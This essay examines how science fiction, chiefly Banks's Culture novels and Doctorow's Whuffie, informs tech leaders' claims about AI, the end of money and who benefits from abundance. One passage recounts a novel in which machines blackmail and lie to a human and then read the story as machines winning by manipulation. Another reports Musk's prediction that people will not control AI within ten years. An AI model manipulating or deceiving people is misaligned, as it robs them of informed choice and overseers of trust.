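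By November 2025 Musk was also drawing on the Culture's lack of money. "In those books, money doesn't exist," he told an investment forum in Washington (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years*). He expected work to become optional within 10 to 20 years, like growing vegetables at home, but gave no date for the end of money. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, that money wouldn't matter by 2036. He reasoned that people want money only to buy goods and services, and that machines would make more of both than anyone could consume (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

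In the same interview, Musk said that governments should "issue people cheques" and that he would be happy to pay "trillions in tax", according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. A universal high income is paid in money, and nobody would need the cheques if money had no use. Musk could reply that the cheques are for the years before 2036. But his argument about prices doesn't imply the end of money either. *Despite his new trillionaire status* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes his June 2026 prediction that the output of machines would outgrow the supply of money and cause deflation. Suppose output rises tenfold while people have the same amount of money and spend it at the same speed. Average prices would fall to a tenth of their earlier level. People would need fewer dollars, but they would still pay with them, and the price of a harbour flat might not fall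 at all.

A payment company has plenty of time to make a profit before 2036, so Musk's launch of X Money days after the interview, which Fortune (2026) found ironic, is a weak objection to his prediction that money will end. His attitude to ownership is more revealing. When an interviewer asked him in June about becoming a trillionaire just as money was losing its value, he said his fortune was really shares in companies he had built. He holds more than 80 per cent of the voting shares in SpaceX, and says he needs that control so that the company will build a colony on Mars even if this lowers its short-term profits. If dollars became worthless tomorrow, those shares would still determine who controlled the rockets and robots. The Culture has neither money nor private ownership, whereas Musk predicts the end of money but relies on private ownership for his plans.

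### Who gets the abundance

The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, replied to Musk that money will be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In a 2024 essay, he had warned that AI could let a small elite thrive while everyone else struggled, and he proposes a universal basic income as the remedy. In effect, Khosla accepts that machines will make nearly everything but doubts that everyone will benefit, as the science fiction reader James Bodi did in 2002. Khosla has a financial interest in AI, so he has little to gain from this warning.

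Economists who spoke to *Fortune* had similar doubts. Samuel Solomon of Temple University said that finding the political will to pay everyone an income was a separate problem, and that the political arrangements would matter as much as the technology. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania worried that the people who get rich from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. She also doubted Musk's timeline, because robots are still expensive and specialized.

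Critics of Musk more often accuse him of misreading Banks, who was a socialist. Schiller, in *The Culture War*, quotes a 2010 interview in which Banks said he pretty much despised American libertarianism and wondered how its supporters had missed the absence of money and private property in his books. Schiller suggests that billionaires may like the Culture because its citizens live much as they do already. He also thinks readers can imagine their own origins for the Culture, which is already fully formed in the first novel. A socialist can suppose that a revolution produced it, and a libertarian that free markets did. Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, agrees that the Culture is the utopia Musk says he is building, but thinks Musk's class prevents him from seeing what else it is.

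The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* uses Marx to defend Musk. It argues that Marx expected capitalism to grow more productive until scarcity ended, so entrepreneurs like Musk and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos are helping to bring the Culture about. This is reasonable as far as it goes, since someone has to build the robots, but it leaves out that Marx also expected workers to take over the factories. Il Foglio's *Elon Musk's version* (2026) defends Musk differently, by judging the entrepreneur separately from the politician, whose views it often finds reprehensible. That is hard to do here, because who should own the robots is both a political and a commercial question.

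In his 1994 essay, Banks suggested how a society like the Culture might begin. He argued that people living in self-sufficient ships and habitats would be hard for any central power to control, and would depend on one another too much to tolerate great inequality. A Mars colony controlled by one shareholder would test the claim about central power. But Banks didn't think he was predicting our future, and told CNN in 2008 that "the Culture isn't us."

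### Whuffie in one sentence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what might go right with AI, in October 2024. He expects human labour to keep some economic value for a while, because people will do whatever AI still does badly or expensively. He thinks this will eventually end and society will need a new way to organize the economy. He suggests a large basic income, but suspects it would be only part of the answer. His other ideas include "Perhaps the economy runs on Whuffie points", and he adds that all of them have many possible problems. He doesn't mention that Doctorow had called Whuffie a terrible currency eight years earlier.

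Another of Amodei's ideas comes closer to a working reputation economy. AI systems would run a capitalist economy among themselves and give people resources for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding in humans, a judgment ultimately based on human values. Under Whuffie, a person's neighbours do the judging, and they overlook people like the poor foster mother in Doctorow's 2016 essay. A well-informed machine might notice her. But people would soon learn to do whatever the machines rewarded, and anyone they undervalued would have nobody else to ask for resources.

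Whuffie rarely comes up by name in the AI debate of 2025 and 2026. Reputation in a looser sense comes up more often. For example, the blog essay *A Lobster Just Took Your Job* lists reputation, creativity, governance and decision-making as what will still give people value once AI does the work. The essay is one blogger's opinion, and it doesn't claim that reputation will replace payment.

Amodei relies more on Banks. He disagrees with Heath, who thought hobbies could not give a life meaning. Amodei thinks most meaning comes from relationships, and that few people mind that someone else is better at what they enjoy. He ends with *The Player of Games*, in which Gurgeh travels to a cruel empire that chooses its rulers by a complicated game, and beats the emperor at it. Amodei takes this as a sign that fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are a winning strategy, even in a contest designed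 by people who despise those values.

The plot only partly supports him. Gurgeh wins by playing like a citizen of the Culture. But a drone blackmailed him into going, the Culture's secret service lied to him about why he was there, and the emperor dies when the same drone reflects a shot meant for Gurgeh. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, read the story as one in which the machines win by manipulation. Gurgeh's autonomy has little to do with the empire's collapse.

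On his blog Continuations, the investor Albert Wenger sees a longing to submit to gods in Amodei's essay. He cites its title, which comes from a poem, its ending with the Culture, and Claude's reply that it associates "loving grace" with Jesus Christ. This is weak evidence, since the essay is mostly about disease and poverty, though one of Banks's Minds does describe itself as close to a god.

Other leaders have praised the same novels. Boucher and McAvan quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, calling the Culture the best picture of life after human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015, and Bezos tried to adapt the series for television until Banks's estate withdrew. Boucher and McAvan also list Sam Altman of OpenAI among Banks's declared readers, but their only evidence is that commentators compare OpenAI's plans with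 the Culture. Altman has moved away from basic income, and in April 2026 he told *The Atlantic* that he preferred "collective ownership".

### Doctorow on AI

Doctorow, who invented Whuffie, has written a book about AI that is mostly about bosses, wages and share prices. *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, which he previewed in a December 2025 lecture at the University of Washington, defines a "centaur" as a person whom a machine assists and a "reverse centaur" as a person who assists a machine. His example of a reverse centaur is an Amazon delivery driver, whose eyes and mouth are watched by cameras and who loses points for looking the wrong way or singing. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, adds from the book that drivers must sign in to at least nine apps. The driver's points are a score, as Whuffie is, but the employer sets it and neighbours'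 opinions don't count.

Doctorow thinks companies exaggerate AI because investors pay far more for firms they expect to grow. He says the market values Amazon at 36 dollars for every dollar it earns, and the retailer Target at 10. Once a company controls most of its market, he argues, it needs a new story about growth, and the current one is that AI will let employers sack their staff. In May, Doctorow (2026) described the AI boom as the latest in a line of swindles by monopolists who need to convince investors that they can still grow.

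He argues that AI can help people do their jobs but can't replace them. A hospital could use it as a second opinion and have its radiologists read 98 X-rays a day instead of 100, so they have time to check again. He says investors are betting instead that hospitals will sack nine in ten radiologists and blame the remaining one for the machine's mistakes.

In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler (2025) replied that Doctorow doesn't understand what AI is or where it is heading. In 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which supports Miessler on this point. But Doctorow said in the lecture that there would still be a problem if AI could do everyone's job, because society would have to look after the people it replaced. His main question is who a machine works for and who it works against, and that question becomes more important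 as the machines improve.

Doctorow's lecture also describes a friend, a law professor, who used to learn a lot just from seeing that a student had a reference letter, because busy colleagues wouldn't write one for a mediocre student. Now chatbots write the letters, so she gets a flood of them and asks another chatbot to summarize them. Praise used to be informative partly because it took effort to write, and a reputation economy that relied on written praise would have the same problem.

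### What people have built

Stross has argued that Silicon Valley's billionaires are trying to build the science fiction they read when they were young, including the parts meant as warnings. In a few cases, a product is clearly linked to a story. SpaceX lands its rockets on barges that Musk named after Banks's fictional spaceships. According to a *Guardian* essay that Pam (2025) reposted as *The big idea*, Banks's "neural lace", a brain mesh that connects a person to machines, directly inspired Musk's company Neuralink, which makes brain implants. In 2016 Musk publicly argued that people would need a neural lace to avoid becoming the pets of AI. Scientists had already put experimental implants into patients' brains, so Banks probably influenced Musk's ambitions more than the technology. The Whuffie Bank took more from fiction than Neuralink did, including its name.

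Boucher and McAvan think the Culture novels serve technology leaders mainly as "ideological readymades", stories that a leader can pick up to explain or excuse what the company is doing. They don't claim that these leaders are simply trying to make the novels come true. They point to the Culture's secret service, which does ugly things for good ends, and argue that leaders can use the promise of a beautiful future run by kindly machines to excuse lost jobs and weakened democracy now.

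The danger they describe is real, but they infer it mostly from a resemblance between the novels and Silicon Valley politics. They suggest, for instance, that Musk named his private company Excession, after a mysterious superior object in one of the novels, because he sees himself as an intellect beyond ordinary morality. Schiller offers a simpler possibility, that Musk just likes lasers and spaceships.

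Evidence about ordinary audiences is also limited. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had seen more films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have changed their minds, or people who already feared such weapons may have watched more of them.

### What governments have done

Fiction has occasionally influenced government policy. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts that Reagan asked his most senior general whether this could happen, and the general reported back a week later that the problem was much worse than that. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The film prompted Reagan's question, but the directive also depended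 on the general's alarming answer.

The best-known case involving AI is weaker. In October 2023 Bruce Reed, a senior aide to President Joe Biden, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI shortly before signing an executive order on the technology. Reed said the film gave Biden more to worry about, but officials had been working on the order for months.

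Nothing similar seems to have happened with stories about abundance. The Spectator's *The banality of Elon's chat with Rishi* (2023) noted that Sunak and Musk treated science fiction as a useful guide to AI, but Sunak's government did not then plan a universal high income. More recently, the British investment minister, Jason Stockwood, said the government was considering a basic income because some industries would disappear and their workers would need time to retrain, an argument he could make without drawing on Banks.

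Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and politics, have a stricter test for when a vision of the future has taken hold. In 2009 they compared nuclear power in the United States, where officials saw themselves as containing a dangerous technology, with nuclear power in South Korea, where officials saw it as a way to develop the nation. Each vision affected laws and budgets for decades. They call such visions "sociotechnical imaginaries", which by their later definition must be widely shared, performed in public and backed by institutions. Musk performs his vision in public constantly, and many people in technology share it. No government has organized itself around it, but his companies, which are building the robots, are also large institutions.

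### Do stories open up the future or close it off?

*Economic Science Fictions* (2018), a collection of essays and stories edited by the sociologist William Davies, treats imagining other economies as a step towards changing the present one. Doctorow agrees, saying in his lecture that science fiction can't predict anything and that his job is "to think of a dozen alternatives before breakfast". He worries about fans who believe they are "reading the future", many of whom, he says, now promote AI. He sees claims that a technology can develop in only one way as demands that people stop looking for alternatives.

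Musk's July interview shows what Doctorow is worried about. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a partial transcript, Musk says that people will probably not be in control in ten years and that he still sees some risk from killer robots. He says he can't see any way to stop AI, so he has decided to enjoy the ride. Banks's Culture makes this attitude more comfortable, because its humans have given up control and live very well. But Musk may have become a fatalist without Banks's influence. He says he became one because his attempt to restrain Google by helping to found OpenAI ended up speeding up AI.

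Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI and found that the hopes in them were paired with fears. The hope of a life without work, for example, was paired with the fear of becoming useless. With Kate Coughlan, they then presented eight common stories about AI to a representative sample of the British public. Only two, about easier lives and longer lives, excited more people than they worried. Respondents also felt they had no influence over how AI developed, and some blamed the power of companies or governments. This feeling may come less from fiction than from an accurate understanding of who makes the decisions.

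Stories seem to widen the debate when people compare several of them. Frase compared *Star Trek* with Whuffie to distinguish futures that have the same machines but different owners, and Amodei's sentence about Whuffie does this to a lesser extent. Musk refers only to Banks's Culture series, which he calls the most accurate. When he said in 2025 that money would become irrelevant, Salon's *Work is "optional" and irrelevant money* asked what would replace it and how people would get the things that machines can't make. Bellamy answered that question with equal credit and Doctorow with a score, but Banks seldom had to answer it because the Culture has so much room and so many Minds.
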